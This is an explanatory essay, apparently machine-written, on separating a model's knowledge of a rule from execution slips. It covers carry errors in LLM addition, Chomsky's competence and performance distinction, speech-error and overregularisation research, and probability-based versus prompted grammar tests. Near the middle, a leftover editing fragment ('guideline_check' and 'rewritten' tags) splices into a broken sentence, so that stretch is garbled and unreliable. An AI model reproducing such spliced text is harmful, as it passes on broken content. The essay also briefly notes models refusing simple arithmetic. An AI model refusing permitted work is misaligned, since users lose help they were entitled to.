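# Separating rule knowledge from execution errors when evaluating model capabilities

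## What does it mean to know a rule and still break it?

Competence is what a system knows or can compute about a task, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. Linguists introduced the distinction because fluent speakers regularly produce ungrammatical sentences even though they still know the grammar. Evaluators of AI models face the same problem when a model usually follows a rule but occasionally breaks it. The model may lack the rule, or it may have the rule and make an error applying it, and a single wrong answer can look the same in both cases.

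Suppose an evaluator asks a language model to add 100 pairs of random nine-digit numbers, and it gets 97 of the sums right. The schoolbook method is to work column by column from the right, adding the digits, writing down the last digit of the total, and carrying a one to the next column if the total is ten or more. The score doesn't show whether the model knows this method. The three wrong sums could have at least four causes.

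The model might know the method but slip at scattered points. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on sums of up to 100 digits and found that accuracy dropped as the numbers grew. Many of the mistakes fell on what they call close carries, which are columns that add to exactly 9 or 10. The models carried a one when the column added to 9, or failed to carry when it added to 10. The researchers compared these mistakes with a random process in which each close carry goes wrong independently with probability p, so a sum with n close carries comes out right with probability (1 − p)^n. The fit was often close, though several models erred less than predicted at the last close carry. A hundred nine-digit sums contain about 170 close carries, so three failures would put p a little under 2 percent. At that rate, a 75-digit sum, with around 15 close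 carries, would come out right only about 77 times in 100. The longer sum raises the load, meaning how much the system has to keep track of, while the rule stays the same. Bie and colleagues judge the errors more harshly, as evidence that the models have not found a reliable way of adding.

Or the model might follow a faulty rule for carrying. Suppose it passes a carry through one column whose digits add to 9, but drops it after a second such column in a row. Given 2,347 + 1,655, it writes 3,002 instead of 4,002. It gets every sum like this wrong. A carry reaches two such columns in a row in about three of every hundred random nine-digit sums, so this model also scores around 97%.

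Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found a similar rule in two small models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. Language models write a number from left to right, so they must write the first digit before any of the digits that might send a carry into it. These two models appeared to look ahead exactly one column. In 147 + 255, the middle digits add to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the last column, which is beyond that range. The model in effect guesses between 3 and 4 for the first digit. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that this shortcut would get the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time, and Gemma's measured accuracy was 97.12 percent. However, their calculation treats all nineteen possible column totals as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 comes up one time in ten, so the expected accuracy is about 95 percent, close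 to Mistral's 94.6. Better evidence comes from their five sets of 100 sums, each with a different carrying pattern. The models did well on three sets and struggled on the two in which the middle digits add to 9.

The problems a model gets wrong most often may not be the ones a person would expect. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested a model on addition at three stages of its training. The model scored 96.8 to 100 percent on sums where a carry runs through every digit, but only 65.6 to 73.8 percent on sums that only look as if they have a long carry.

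Those scores leave out replies that hit a limit of 2,048 tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, typically a word, part of a word or a few digits. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens in a reply, and a model that writes out its working column by column can hit the cap before it reaches the answer. An automatic grader then marks the reply wrong because it doesn't contain the correct sum, even though every step so far may have been right.

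Finally, the model might refuse, saying that it cannot do precise arithmetic and suggesting a calculator. Refusals are a much more serious problem when the questions are about, say, dangerous pathogens than when they are about sums. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, notes that evaluators who want to measure the upper limit of a model's capabilities may need to adjust their prompts to reduce refusals.

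A wrong output is a slip, or execution error, if the system has the rule, and a knowledge error if the system lacks the rule or has a different one. The model that drops carries at double nines has a partial rule, which matches the target rule in most cases but differs in an identifiable class of them. An evaluator can learn almost nothing about whether a model knows how to add from a cut-off reply or a refusal until someone gets the model to finish an attempt.

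### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". He argued that linguistic theory describes an ideal speaker-listener who knows the language perfectly and is unaffected by memory limits, distractions and lapses of attention. Only such a person's performance would directly reflect their competence. Real speech is full of false starts, broken rules and sentences that change plan halfway, so linguists, like children learning the language, have to work out the underlying rules from imperfect examples.

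Chomsky's list of things to set aside includes errors in applying one's knowledge, which he calls "random or characteristic". A mistake that recurs in the same sort of place therefore does not necessarily show a gap in knowledge. Slips at close carries are characteristic because they cluster in the hard columns, but a model with a 2 percent slip rate still handles 98 of every 100 such columns correctly, whereas the double-nines model fails on all of its hard cases.

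Chomsky also insists that a grammar describes what a speaker knows, and he leaves the step-by-step process of building a sentence to a theory of performance. By the same reasoning, saying that a model can add does not imply that it works through columns the way a schoolchild does.

The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define performance and competence in terms that avoid the objection that only people can have "knowledge". Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. For addition, the standard is the correct sum, and the ideal conditions would include enough room to write out the working and a prompt that the model does not refuse. They would also exclude quirks of how text enters the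 model, which are irrelevant to the rule of addition. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, apparently because its software splits digits into tokens of three and leaves a shorter token at other lengths.

A person or a model can perform well without competence, or perform badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who does well on a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. A model that looks up its answers in an enormous table of memorised sums is like the student who cheats. It could score 100 on familiar problems and still be unable to solve a new one. A closer parallel to the anxious student is someone who fails a problem in mental arithmetic but solves it at once with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use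 the distinction almost entirely to explain away language models' successes, and seldom ask whether a failure hides a competence. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, uses "anthropomorphism" for the mistake of reading human-like abilities into a model too readily, and "anthropodenial" or "anthropocentric bias" for the mistake of dismissing an ability because it does not take a human form.

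` text's absence of them, so none need justifying.
- "Useful check on reliability" is kept because it states what the test is good for.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use a much stricter standard for competence. They require correct answers across a whole family of problems that share one rule, at every size and in every equivalent wording. Their test problems put people in a line ("Amy is in front of Bob") and ask whether one of the two people at the ends is in front of the other. With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 answered 77.5 percent of the questions correctly in the original wording, but got both of two equivalent wordings right in only 56.8 percent of pairs. This standard is a useful check on reliability, but it cannot separate execution errors from missing rules, because a single slip also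 violates it. Jiang and Zhai are clear that a violation does not identify its cause. Whether a model can have rules at all is also disputed. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* that no finite record of correct sums determines which rule produced them.

### How a language model arrives at a digit

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the notation of *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a token with score z_i gets probability

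exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is a setting called temperature. The software then picks a token by a weighted random draw, which is what "sampling" means, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A wrong digit, once written, becomes part of what the model reads at the next step.

Suppose a model has only two candidate digits for a column, and the correct one scores four points higher. At a temperature of 1, the wrong digit has a probability of 1.8 percent. Halving the temperature cuts that to about 0.03 percent, and doubling it raises it to about 12 percent. So a model can score the right digit much higher at every column and still occasionally write a wrong one, and a second run of the same prompt would probably be correct.

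At temperature zero, the software should always take the most likely token, so every run should be the same. In practice, the hardware performs its calculations in a slightly varying order, which slightly changes the probabilities. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that at temperature zero the small model gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24 percent of repeated runs, and llama3.1-8b in about 9 percent, though these are differences in wording and many are presumably harmless. With the temperature above zero, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that the variation has a negligible effect on probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. It is therefore more likely to change a digit when the model is evenly split between two than when it favours one at 98 percent. Evaluators also cannot always choose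 the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set it.

Whether an error disappears on a second run does not reliably show whether it was a slip or came from not knowing the rule. The one-column lookahead that Baeumel and colleagues describe can only produce a guess when the middle digits add to 9, so its answer to the same sum may change from run to run even though the rule is defective. A model at temperature zero can also repeat a slip on one sum indefinitely while handling every similar sum correctly.

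### What evaluators measure, and what a misreading costs

A capability evaluation tests how well an AI model does on a defined set of tasks. A scaffold, which van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. Elicitation is getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, more computation or further training.

Tool access and reasoning settings can both change a score substantially without changing the underlying model. In tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost accuracy on long sums but largely kept it when it could run short Python scripts. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the tool's answer wrongly. On Jiang and Zhai's ordering problems, GPT-5.4 got 77.1 percent right with its reasoning setting at "none" and 97.7 percent at "low", where it writes out some working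 before it answers. The GPT-5.4 result is good evidence that the 77.1 percent understated what the model could compute. The Gemini result is weaker evidence about the model's own addition, because Python did the adding. It shows what the model and its scaffold can do together, which is often what a user cares about.

An evaluator who mistakes execution errors for ignorance of the rule will underestimate the model. Suppose the model has an independent 3 percent chance of getting each of the 100 sums wrong on any attempt. Asking for each sum three times and taking the majority answer lowers the failure rate to below 3 in 1,000. A user who did this would get much better results than the evaluation suggested. If the task is dangerous, this underestimate, which is part of what evaluators call the elicitation gap, makes the model seem safer than it is.

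Treating ignorance of a rule as an execution slip overstates what a model can do. The double-nines model gives the same wrong answer each time it is asked, even over three attempts. Tests on random numbers can also understate how often this error affects real users, because a shop's accounts are full of prices like 4,999. When somebody adds a fee of 3 to that price, the model writes 4,002 instead of 5,002.

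## How do linguists tell a slip of the tongue from a gap in knowledge?

Language teachers, like model evaluators, need to tell slips from gaps in knowledge. A student who writes "she go to school" may not know that English adds an -s to the verb after "she", or may know it well and have written in a hurry. In a 1967 paper, *The Significance of Learners' Errors*, the applied linguist Pit Corder called slips "mistakes" and knowledge errors simply "errors". Mistakes are lapses of performance caused by things like tiredness, strong emotion or a failure of memory. They follow no system, and speakers usually notice them straight away and can correct them. Errors are systematic and show which rules the learner is using at the time.

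Suppose an English speaker learning French says "elle regarde les" for "she looks at them". French puts the pronoun before the verb: "elle les regarde". If the learner gets this wrong with every pronoun and every verb, they are applying English word order to French, and a teacher can explain the French rule. If they do it once in a long conversation and fix it immediately, there is nothing to teach. Corder concluded that slips like this, which he called mistakes, have no significance for language learning, but admitted that they are hard to tell apart from gaps in knowledge. A single sentence is never enough to tell, because it can't show whether the learner gets the rule wrong consistently.

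Wijnen (1992), in *Incidental Word and Sound Errors in Young Speakers*, collected the slips of two Dutch boys, one aged two and the other three. Children that young constantly break the rules of adult Dutch, so Wijnen counted only departures from the way each boy normally spoke. Two people who had transcribed hours of the recordings picked out anything that sounded unusual for that boy, and Wijnen threw out the doubtful cases. Even so, some kinds of slip were impossible to identify. Small children often leave out words, so an accidental omission looks the same as a habitual one. One of the boys regularly replaced consonants made at the back of the mouth, such as k, with t-like ones, so nobody could tell whether he sometimes said t for k by accident too.

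### The rules that survive a slip

Adults are easier to study because their usual way of speaking is stable. Fromkin (1971), in *The Non-Anomalous Nature of Anomalous Utterances*, used more than 600 slips to argue that people keep applying the rules of their language even as they slip. One speaker meant to say "an eating marathon" and said "a meeting arathon". The m had moved from the start of "marathon" to the start of "eating". English uses "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, and the speaker said the "a" that "meeting" requires. Another speaker meant to say "a current argument" and said "an arrent curgument". Nobody learns "an arrent" by hearing it, so the speaker must have applied the rule for "a" and "an" after the sounds had changed places.

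The plural works the same way. A speaker who intended "tab stops" swapped the b and the p and said "tap stabs". The plural ending sounds like s after a p, as in "stops", and like z after a b, as in "stabs". The speaker pronounced the ending as z, but it would have stayed an s if the speaker had only exchanged two sounds in a finished phrase.

Another speaker turned "play the victor" into "flay the pictor". Swapping p and v would have produced "vlay", but English words don't begin with vl. The speaker said f instead, which is v without the vibration of the vocal cords, and many English words begin with fl. This example is less clear than the others because Fromkin also considers the possibility that the speaker exchanged only one property of the two consonants and never had a v in that position.

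To explain these cases, Fromkin proposes that speakers build a sentence in a fixed order. They choose the words and line up their sounds, then settle details such as "a" or "an" and the form of the plural, and finally apply the general sound rules of the language. A speaker who makes a mistake in lining up the sounds can still complete the later steps correctly. Slips with whole words are also orderly, with nouns usually swapping with nouns and verbs with verbs, as when someone said "a laboratory in our own computer" instead of "a computer in our own laboratory".

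Fromkin and some colleagues and friends collected these slips by ear, and Fromkin points out that they must have missed many and may have been listening for certain kinds. The collection is good evidence that such slips happen, but it cannot show how often.

### How often adults slip

Measuring how often people make slips requires checking everything they said, including the parts without slips. Garnham, Shillcock and colleagues did this for transcribed British conversations in *Slips of the tongue in the London-Lund corpus of spontaneous conversation* (1981). They found 191 slips in 34 texts of 5,000 words each, all from speakers who did not know they were being recorded. That is about one slip every 890 words, or one every six minutes at 150 words a minute.

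The texts also contain some speech from people who knew about the recording, always well under 5,000 words per text. The true total is therefore between 170,000 and 340,000 words, and the rate of listed slips is between about 0.6 and 1.1 per thousand words.

Garnham and colleagues nevertheless call their estimate conservative, because they had to leave out so many possible slips. The transcribers were sometimes unsure what a person had said, and sometimes a slip looked like a change of plan. For example, a speaker who said "for a", then a k sound, then "second" might have been saying the c of "second" too early or starting to say "a couple of seconds". The published transcripts also replace people's names with invented ones, which hides any slip in which a sound came from a name. Nobody could ask the speakers what they had meant to say.

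The two boys Wijnen studied made roughly 5 to 7 slips per thousand words, at least five times the adult rate. Wijnen attributes most of the difference between children and adults to practice. If that is right, a high slip rate can come from a lack of practice as well as a lack of knowledge.

The number of slips per word is a poor guide to how well people apply a particular rule, because most words give no opportunity to break it. Five of the 191 slips were wrong tag questions, such as "he'll be here himself soon after nine, isn't he". Five in 170,000 words is a very low rate, but people ask few tag questions, so it might be a noticeable share of the ones they asked. Comparing a slip with a missing rule requires knowing how often people make the error when the rule applies.

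### Slips that are easy to predict

Bock and Miller (1991), in *Broken Agreement*, controlled those opportunities by playing sentence openings to 40 American students, who had to repeat each one as fast as they could and add an ending. A student who heard "The key to the cabinets" might say "The key to the cabinets were on the table". The verb should be singular because there is one key, but the plural "cabinets" comes right before it. Psychologists call this an agreement error, although it is a mistake in Corder's sense.

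The students produced 800 usable sentences with a verb that showed number, as "was" and "were" do, and 63 of the verbs were wrong. Of those 63 errors, 57 came after openings that mixed a singular noun with a plural one. When both nouns were singular, as in "the key to the cabinet", students chose a wrong verb twice in 320 attempts, so they clearly knew that a singular subject takes a singular verb.

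Students made many more errors when the second noun was plural than when the first was. Openings like "the key to the cabinets" led to 50 wrong verbs in 320 attempts, while openings like "the keys to the cabinet" led to only 7 in 320. Many endings had verbs like "fell", which are the same in the singular and the plural, and only about five in eight endings across the experiment had a verb that could be scored as right or wrong. If that proportion also held for openings like "the key to the cabinets", students who had to choose between a singular and a plural verb chose the wrong one about a quarter of the time.

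Despite the high error rate, the pattern of errors suggests that these speakers don't have a different rule. Some grammarians have proposed that they do, and that the verb agrees with the nearest noun. But someone who followed that rule would say "the keys to the cabinet was" as readily as "the key to the cabinets were", and would do so every time. The students mostly got both right, and far more of their errors followed a plural noun than a singular one. Bock and Miller found the same imbalance outside the laboratory. In the collections of agreement errors available to them, a plural noun had attracted the verb in 82 percent of 83 cases.

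The style writer H. W. Fowler complained that some writers are "as easily drawn off the scent as young hounds", and blamed carelessness or inexperience. He was right to treat the error as a lapse, but it is a remarkably regular one. We can predict fairly well where educated adults will break a rule they all know from just the two nouns in a sentence.

### "Goed" and "breaked"

Young English speakers add the regular -ed ending to irregular verbs, producing forms like "goed", "breaked" and "comed". Linguists call this overregularisation. Children rarely hear these forms from their parents, so they must be producing them with a rule. They also say "broomed" and "speeched", and they readily produce "ricked" when an experimenter invents the verb "rick".

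Many children say "went" and "came" correctly for some time before they first say "goed" or "comed", so their score on a test of irregular verbs falls as their knowledge of English grows. A child who has memorised "went" but hasn't learned the past-tense rule scores higher than one who has learned the rule and sometimes overapplies it.

Marcus, Ullman and colleagues (1990), in *Overregularization*, measured how common forms like "goed" are in the recorded speech of 69 children. The median rate was 2.5 percent of irregular past tenses. It was the same in the published version, *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), which covered 83 children and 11,521 past tense forms. These rates compare "goed" with "went" and leave out sentences like "yesterday I go", in which the child doesn't mark the past. One boy, Abe, had a rate of 24 percent, far above the rest.

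Marcus and colleagues argue that overregularisations such as "goed" are slips. On their account, a child has a general rule for adding -ed and a memory of each irregular form. Finding "went" in memory stops the child from applying the rule to "go". Children's memories are less reliable than adults', so now and then a child fails to find "went" in time, applies the rule and says "goed". In support of this, the more often parents used an irregular form, the less often their children got it wrong. Adults occasionally make these errors too.

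The past tense of the old verb "to shend", meaning to shame, is "shent", but most people would guess "shended". This error shows a gap in knowledge rather than a failure of retrieval, because a person who has never heard "shent" has no memory of it to retrieve. They fill the gap with the regular "-ed" rule. A child who says "goed" could be making either kind of error, depending on how well the child has learned "went".

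A low average can also hide frequent errors on rare verbs. Suppose a child uses common verbs like "go" and "come" 900 times and always gets them right, but uses rare verbs 40 times and gets half of them wrong. The overall error rate is only 2.1 percent, even though the child hasn't reliably learned the past tense of any of the rare verbs. The psychologist Michael Maratsos found a similar pattern when he went back to some of the same recordings in *More overregularizations after all* (2000). A boy called Adam had an overall error rate of 3.6 percent, but a rate of 54 percent on verbs that he used fewer than ten times in the recordings. These made up 22 of his 53 irregular verbs.

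An average over time can also hide large changes in a child's error rate. Maslen, Theakston and colleagues (2004), in *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English*, recorded one boy, Brian, so often that they caught 8 to 10 percent of everything he said for more than a year, compared with 1 or 2 percent in earlier studies. Brian overregularised 7.8 percent of his irregular past tenses between the ages of two and four, but 43.5 percent in one batch of recordings shortly before his third birthday. Someone testing him at two and a quarter would have found no overregularised verbs, but during the month of that batch would have thought he hardly knew the irregular ones.

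### What justifies a 90 percent threshold?

People who study child language still need a way to decide when a child has learned a form. The psychologist Roger Brown set the best-known standard in *A First Language* (1973), a study of three children called Adam, Eve and Sarah. Brown treated each place where adult grammar requires a form, such as the plural -s after "two", as a test that the child could pass or fail. A child counted as having acquired the form after passing at least 90 percent of these tests in three consecutive speech samples.

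Counting only the places that require the form avoids concluding that a child who seldom talks about the past doesn't know the past tense. The threshold must be below 100 percent for adults to pass. Requiring three samples in a row reduces the chance of passing by luck. If each sample has ten places that require the form, a child whose real success rate is 80 percent has a 38 percent chance of getting at least nine right in one sample, but only about a 5 percent chance of doing so in all three. A child who slips 2 percent of the time would pass all three about 95 percent of the time.

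None of this explains why the figure should be 90 rather than 85 or 95. Brown mainly wanted to compare the order in which children learn fourteen pieces of English grammar, so the exact figure doesn't matter much there as long as it is the same for all fourteen. It matters much more for deciding whether a particular speaker has a particular rule.

Whether speakers pass an accuracy test for a grammatical rule depends on which sentences are sampled. Bock and Miller's students would fail on openings like "the key to the cabinets", after which they chose the right verb only about three-quarters of the time, yet nobody would say they hadn't acquired subject-verb agreement. They would pass easily on ordinary sentences, where the subject is usually right next to the verb.

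The criterion can also be too lenient. A child who adds -ed to every verb would score 100 percent on the regular past tense, because the test counts only verbs that require -ed and ignores errors such as "goed". Bock and Miller also describe a study by Keeney and Wolfe of four-year-olds, who used the right verb form 94 percent of the time when they spoke. But when the children heard "is singing" or "are singing" and had to use the verb to choose between a picture of one bird and a picture of two, they did no better than chance. Their score in speech is good evidence that they could produce the right verb form, but little evidence of whether they could use the same knowledge in other tasks.

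### Five marks of a slip

These cases suggest five useful but fallible signs of a slip. It should be rare, it should become more frequent as the load increases, and the speaker should tend to correct it. It should also fit the other rules of the language, and the speaker's wrong answers should not follow a stable rule of their own.

The rarity of an error is the easiest sign to check and probably the least informative. Adults get the verb wrong after "the key to the cabinets" about a quarter of the time, even though they have the rule. The double-nines adding model has the wrong rule but rarely fails on random nine-digit sums. Unless someone chose the test cases to target a particular rule, an error rate mostly reflects how often the hard cases come up.

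A slip may not become more common when a tester gives the speaker more to keep track of, because it may not depend on that kind of load. Bock and Miller lengthened some of their openings, so that "the key to the cabinets" became "the key to the ornate Victorian cabinets". The longer openings were harder to remember, and accounted for 74 percent of the answers that Bock and Miller had to set aside, mostly because the student had repeated the opening wrongly. But they had almost no effect on agreement. When one noun was singular and the other plural, students chose 28 wrong verbs after short openings and 29 after long ones. Bock and Miller's explanation is that speakers decide whether the verb is singular or plural at a point in planning where the length of the phrase makes little difference.

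Errors from a faulty rule can also appear to depend on load. Longer sums contain more places where a carry has to pass through two nines in a row, so the double-nines model gets much worse as the sums grow, even though it isn't losing track. It would get about 28 percent of random 75-digit sums wrong, somewhat more than the model that slips on 2 percent of close carries, which also gets much worse with length. To test the effect of load itself, one would have to make the sums longer while keeping the number of double nines the same.

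Self-correction, when it happens, is better evidence. A speaker who says "we kept, we keep getting large sums", as someone in the London-Lund recordings did, evidently knows the right form. The lack of a correction is much harder to interpret, because competent adults often leave their slips uncorrected. Speakers corrected 61 percent of the 155 London-Lund slips that Wijnen used for comparison. The Dutch boys corrected 82 percent of theirs, but this figure is probably too high, because Wijnen found many of the boys' slips by looking for self-corrections.

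Children can also strongly resist correction. Marcus and colleagues quote a child who said that her teacher "holded" some baby rabbits. An adult asked whether the teacher had held them, and then whether she had held them tightly. "No, she holded them loosely," the child replied. If Marcus and colleagues are right about overregularisation, the child made the same slip several times, even just after hearing the correct form. It seems more likely that she saw nothing wrong with "holded". And self-correction doesn't always show that the speaker first broke a rule they know, since people also correct remarks that were tactless or unclear.

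"Holded" is a problem for the fourth mark as well, because it follows the regular rule exactly. Most knowledge errors fit some rule, which is why Corder thought them worth studying. When someone says "a meeting arathon", the choice of "a" is evidence that the speaker knows when to use "a" and "an". The evidence that they know the word "marathon" is that its missing m appears at the start of the previous word. An exchange of this kind is unusually good evidence of a slip, because the speaker has produced all the right pieces in the wrong places. "Holded" contains no trace of "held", so it doesn't provide similar evidence that the speaker knows the correct form.

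Slips fit the speaker's own rules, which may differ from the standard ones. One person in Fromkin's collection said "shtick shift" when trying to say "stick shift". Few English words begin with "sht", but this speaker also used words like "shtick" and "shmuck", so the slip fit their own sound rules even though it seems to break those of English.

The last of the five marks is whether the wrong answers follow a rule of their own. When they do, this mark is the most useful of the five. For example, a few well-chosen sums would expose the double-nines model. Looking for a stable rule also produced the best argument against the idea that English speakers make the verb agree with the nearest noun. Whether a pattern is regular enough to count as a rule is partly a statistical question.

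Slips are hard to tell from gaps in knowledge when a learner uses right and wrong forms side by side. Abe said "Daddy comed" and, in the next sentence, "a doctor came". Marcus and colleagues would say that he knew "came" all along and failed to find it the first time. Maratsos takes seriously another possibility, that both forms were correct to Abe, just as many adults accept both "dived" and "dove". In that case Abe did not know that "came" is the only option, and his error was neither a slip nor the result of a stable wrong rule. Maratsos also argues that most children would have low overall rates of overregularisation even if they accepted both forms, so a low rate cannot decide between the two explanations.

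A better test is whether a child keeps making errors on verbs they have already heard and used correctly many times. If the only problem is a weak memory, the errors should soon disappear. Maslen and colleagues found that Brian kept overregularising some verbs for long periods despite hundreds of correct uses by him and his mother. This counts against a simple version of the memory account, although Marcus and colleagues never say how many repetitions a child should need. Researchers can also ask children whether "comed" sounds right. Marcus and colleagues cite experiments in which children judged such forms acceptable. If the forms were only slips, children should reject them, unless their judgements are unreliable too.

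## What can grammaticality judgements show, in people and in language models?

A recording of speech contains only what people happened to say. The London-Lund conversations probably contain neither "the ambassador's tortoise sneezes" nor "the ambassador's tortoise sneeze", and a linguist could search recordings for years without finding either. But an English speaker, if asked, can tell within a few seconds that only the first is grammatical.

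Asking speakers for judgements also helps to identify slips. Bock and Miller's students often said phrases like "the key to the cabinets were", and a linguist who had only the recordings might suspect that this is correct for some speakers. The linguist could check by showing people this sentence in writing next to "the key to the cabinets was" and asking which is better. Linguists call two such sentences a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one feature and only one is grammatical.

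People usually judge grammaticality by rating a sentence, often from 1 to 7, or by picking the better of two. Their answers measure acceptability, which is how good a sentence seems to a particular person at the time. A sentence is grammatical if the rules of the language allow it, even if it seems bad to the person judging it. In *Aspects*, Chomsky treated acceptability as a matter of performance. Someone who judges a sentence has to read it, remember it and work out what it means, and can go wrong at any of these steps.

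### Good sentences that sound bad, and bad ones that sound good

"The dog the cat scratched barked" is clumsy but easy to follow. English lets a speaker put a clause like "the cat scratched" after a noun. "Cat" is a noun too, so the same rule allows "the child owned" after it, which gives "The dog the cat the child owned scratched barked". Most people reject this second sentence. Linguists call the pattern centre embedding, because one clause sits in the middle of another.

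George Miller and Noam Chomsky argued in *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963) that sentences like "The dog the cat the child owned scratched barked" are grammatical, and that people reject them because keeping track of them takes more memory than people have. A reader has to hold three nouns in mind and then match them with three verbs in reverse order. With a pencil, the reader can easily work out that the child owned the cat, the cat scratched the dog, and the dog barked.

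Most people accept "The book that the student I met yesterday borrowed was overdue", which has one relative clause inside another. If English had a rule against this structure, it would exclude every such sentence, whatever the wording. But the difficulty changes with the words, as one would expect if the trouble is memory.

Readers can lose track of a sentence's structure and miss an error. "The book that the student who the library fined was overdue" has no verb to go with "student", yet many people don't notice. The psychologists Edward Gibson and James Thomas reported in 1999 that people rated sentences like this about as highly without the verb as with it.

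"More people have been to Russia than I have" also sounds fine at first. It has circulated among linguists since at least 1984, when Mario Montalbetti included it in his dissertation. A normal sentence of this type, such as "More people have been to Russia than have been to Iceland", compares two numbers of people. "Than I have" mentions only one person, so there is no second number to compare. Someone who tries to paraphrase the sentence might suggest "people have been to Russia more often than I have" or "I'm not the only one who has been to Russia", and then notice that it means neither.

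In both cases people change their minds without learning anything new about English. They already had the knowledge needed for the second judgement, so the first was a poor guide to what they knew. Quick ratings can therefore be too high or too low.

The second judgement isn't always right either. In 2000 the linguist William Snyder showed that people who see several examples of certain ungrammatical sentences start to accept them more often. A change of mind is more convincing when the person can also explain it, for example by saying who owned, who scratched and who barked.

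### Two ways to test a model

An evaluator can test a language model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences of a minimal pair, or by asking it which sentence is better. Hu and Levy (2023) did both in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, using pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied".

The first method multiplies together the probabilities that the model gives to each token in turn, which gives the probability of the whole sentence:

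P(Every child has studied) = P(Every) × P(child | Every) × P(has | Every child) × P(studied | Every child has)

The vertical bar means "given the words so far". Both sentences start with "Every child", so the factors for those two words are the same and cancel out. Suppose the model assigns "has" a 10 percent chance of coming next and "have" only 0.2 percent, then assigns "studied" a 0.1 percent chance after "has" and 0.2 percent after "have". "Has" is 50 times as probable as "have", but "studied" is half as probable after "has" as after "have". The grammatical sentence is therefore 25 times as probable as the other, and the evaluator marks the pair as correct.

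In the second method, the evaluator shows the model both sentences, numbered 1 and 2, asks which is better English, and compares the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". The evaluator then swaps the sentences and asks again, so a model that always prefers "1" would get exactly half of the questions right. The evaluator can also show one sentence at a time and ask whether it is good English, yes or no.

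To answer these questions, a model has to understand what "better English" means and match its preference to the right number. Knowing that "every child" takes "has" requires neither skill. Researchers call such extra requirements auxiliary demands. A model that had learned English grammar but had never seen the word "grammatical" could fail a test that used the word.

### How much difference does asking make?

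Hu and Levy compared the two methods on three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. The models had four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two endings ("The archer released the arrow" or "the interview"), judging single sentences, and choosing between the two sentences of a pair. The last two tasks used 735 minimal pairs, more than half of them from BLiMP, a standard collection of 67 sets of 1,000 English pairs.

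Comparing probabilities nearly always gave the better score, and the exceptions Hu and Levy list were all in the first two tasks. Models that did better than chance on the grammar questions scored higher when they saw both sentences than when they judged one at a time.

The gap on single sentences arises partly because comparing probabilities is an easier test. Hu and Levy's probability comparisons always used both sentences, while a model answering yes or no saw only one. Comparing probabilities still gave better results when the question showed the model both sentences, which is a fairer test.

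A small trial in Chinese had the opposite result. GPT-3.5 chose the right sentence about 80 percent of the time when asked, but assigned it the higher probability only about 60 percent of the time. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may need some preceding Chinese text to score a Chinese sentence well. So neither method is always better, and the lower score may understate what the model knows.

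Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether these demands reduce the performance of weaker models more, as they do for young children in psychology experiments. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The grammar test included 650 BLiMP pairs, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

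They measured the gap between the two methods in log odds. If a model gets 80 percent right by probability and 60 percent right when asked, the odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, and the gap is ln(4/1.5), or about 0.98. Across all the models, the gap on grammar shrank as the models grew. But two of the five model families, Pythia and OLMo, barely did better than chance at any size when asked, so their gaps stayed about the same.

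The evidence that the gap exists is stronger than the evidence that it shrinks. For grammar, the effect of model size was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and Hu and Frank used a single wording of the question. They found a clearer pattern in predicting the last word of a passage. As OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model trained, its direct predictions soon levelled off at a high standard, while its answers to a question about the next word kept improving for much longer.

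All 13 were base models, which have had no extra training in following instructions. Small base models unsurprisingly have trouble with a request to "respond with 1 or 2". Today's chatbots have been trained extensively to answer questions, so we can infer little about them from the size of these gaps.

### Do models just say yes?

The best-known argument about these methods began with Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023). *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* asked three models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models did little better than chance on some kinds of sentence, gave different answers when asked again, and tended to answer yes. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models' knowledge of language differs from people's.

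A tendency to say yes can hide a model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Suppose a model gives "yes" a 90 percent probability after every grammatical sentence and a 60 percent probability after every ungrammatical one. If it always gives its more likely answer, it will say yes every time and score 50 percent on a test with equal numbers of each. But if an evaluator counted the answer as yes only when the probability of "yes" was above 75 percent, the same model would score 100 percent.

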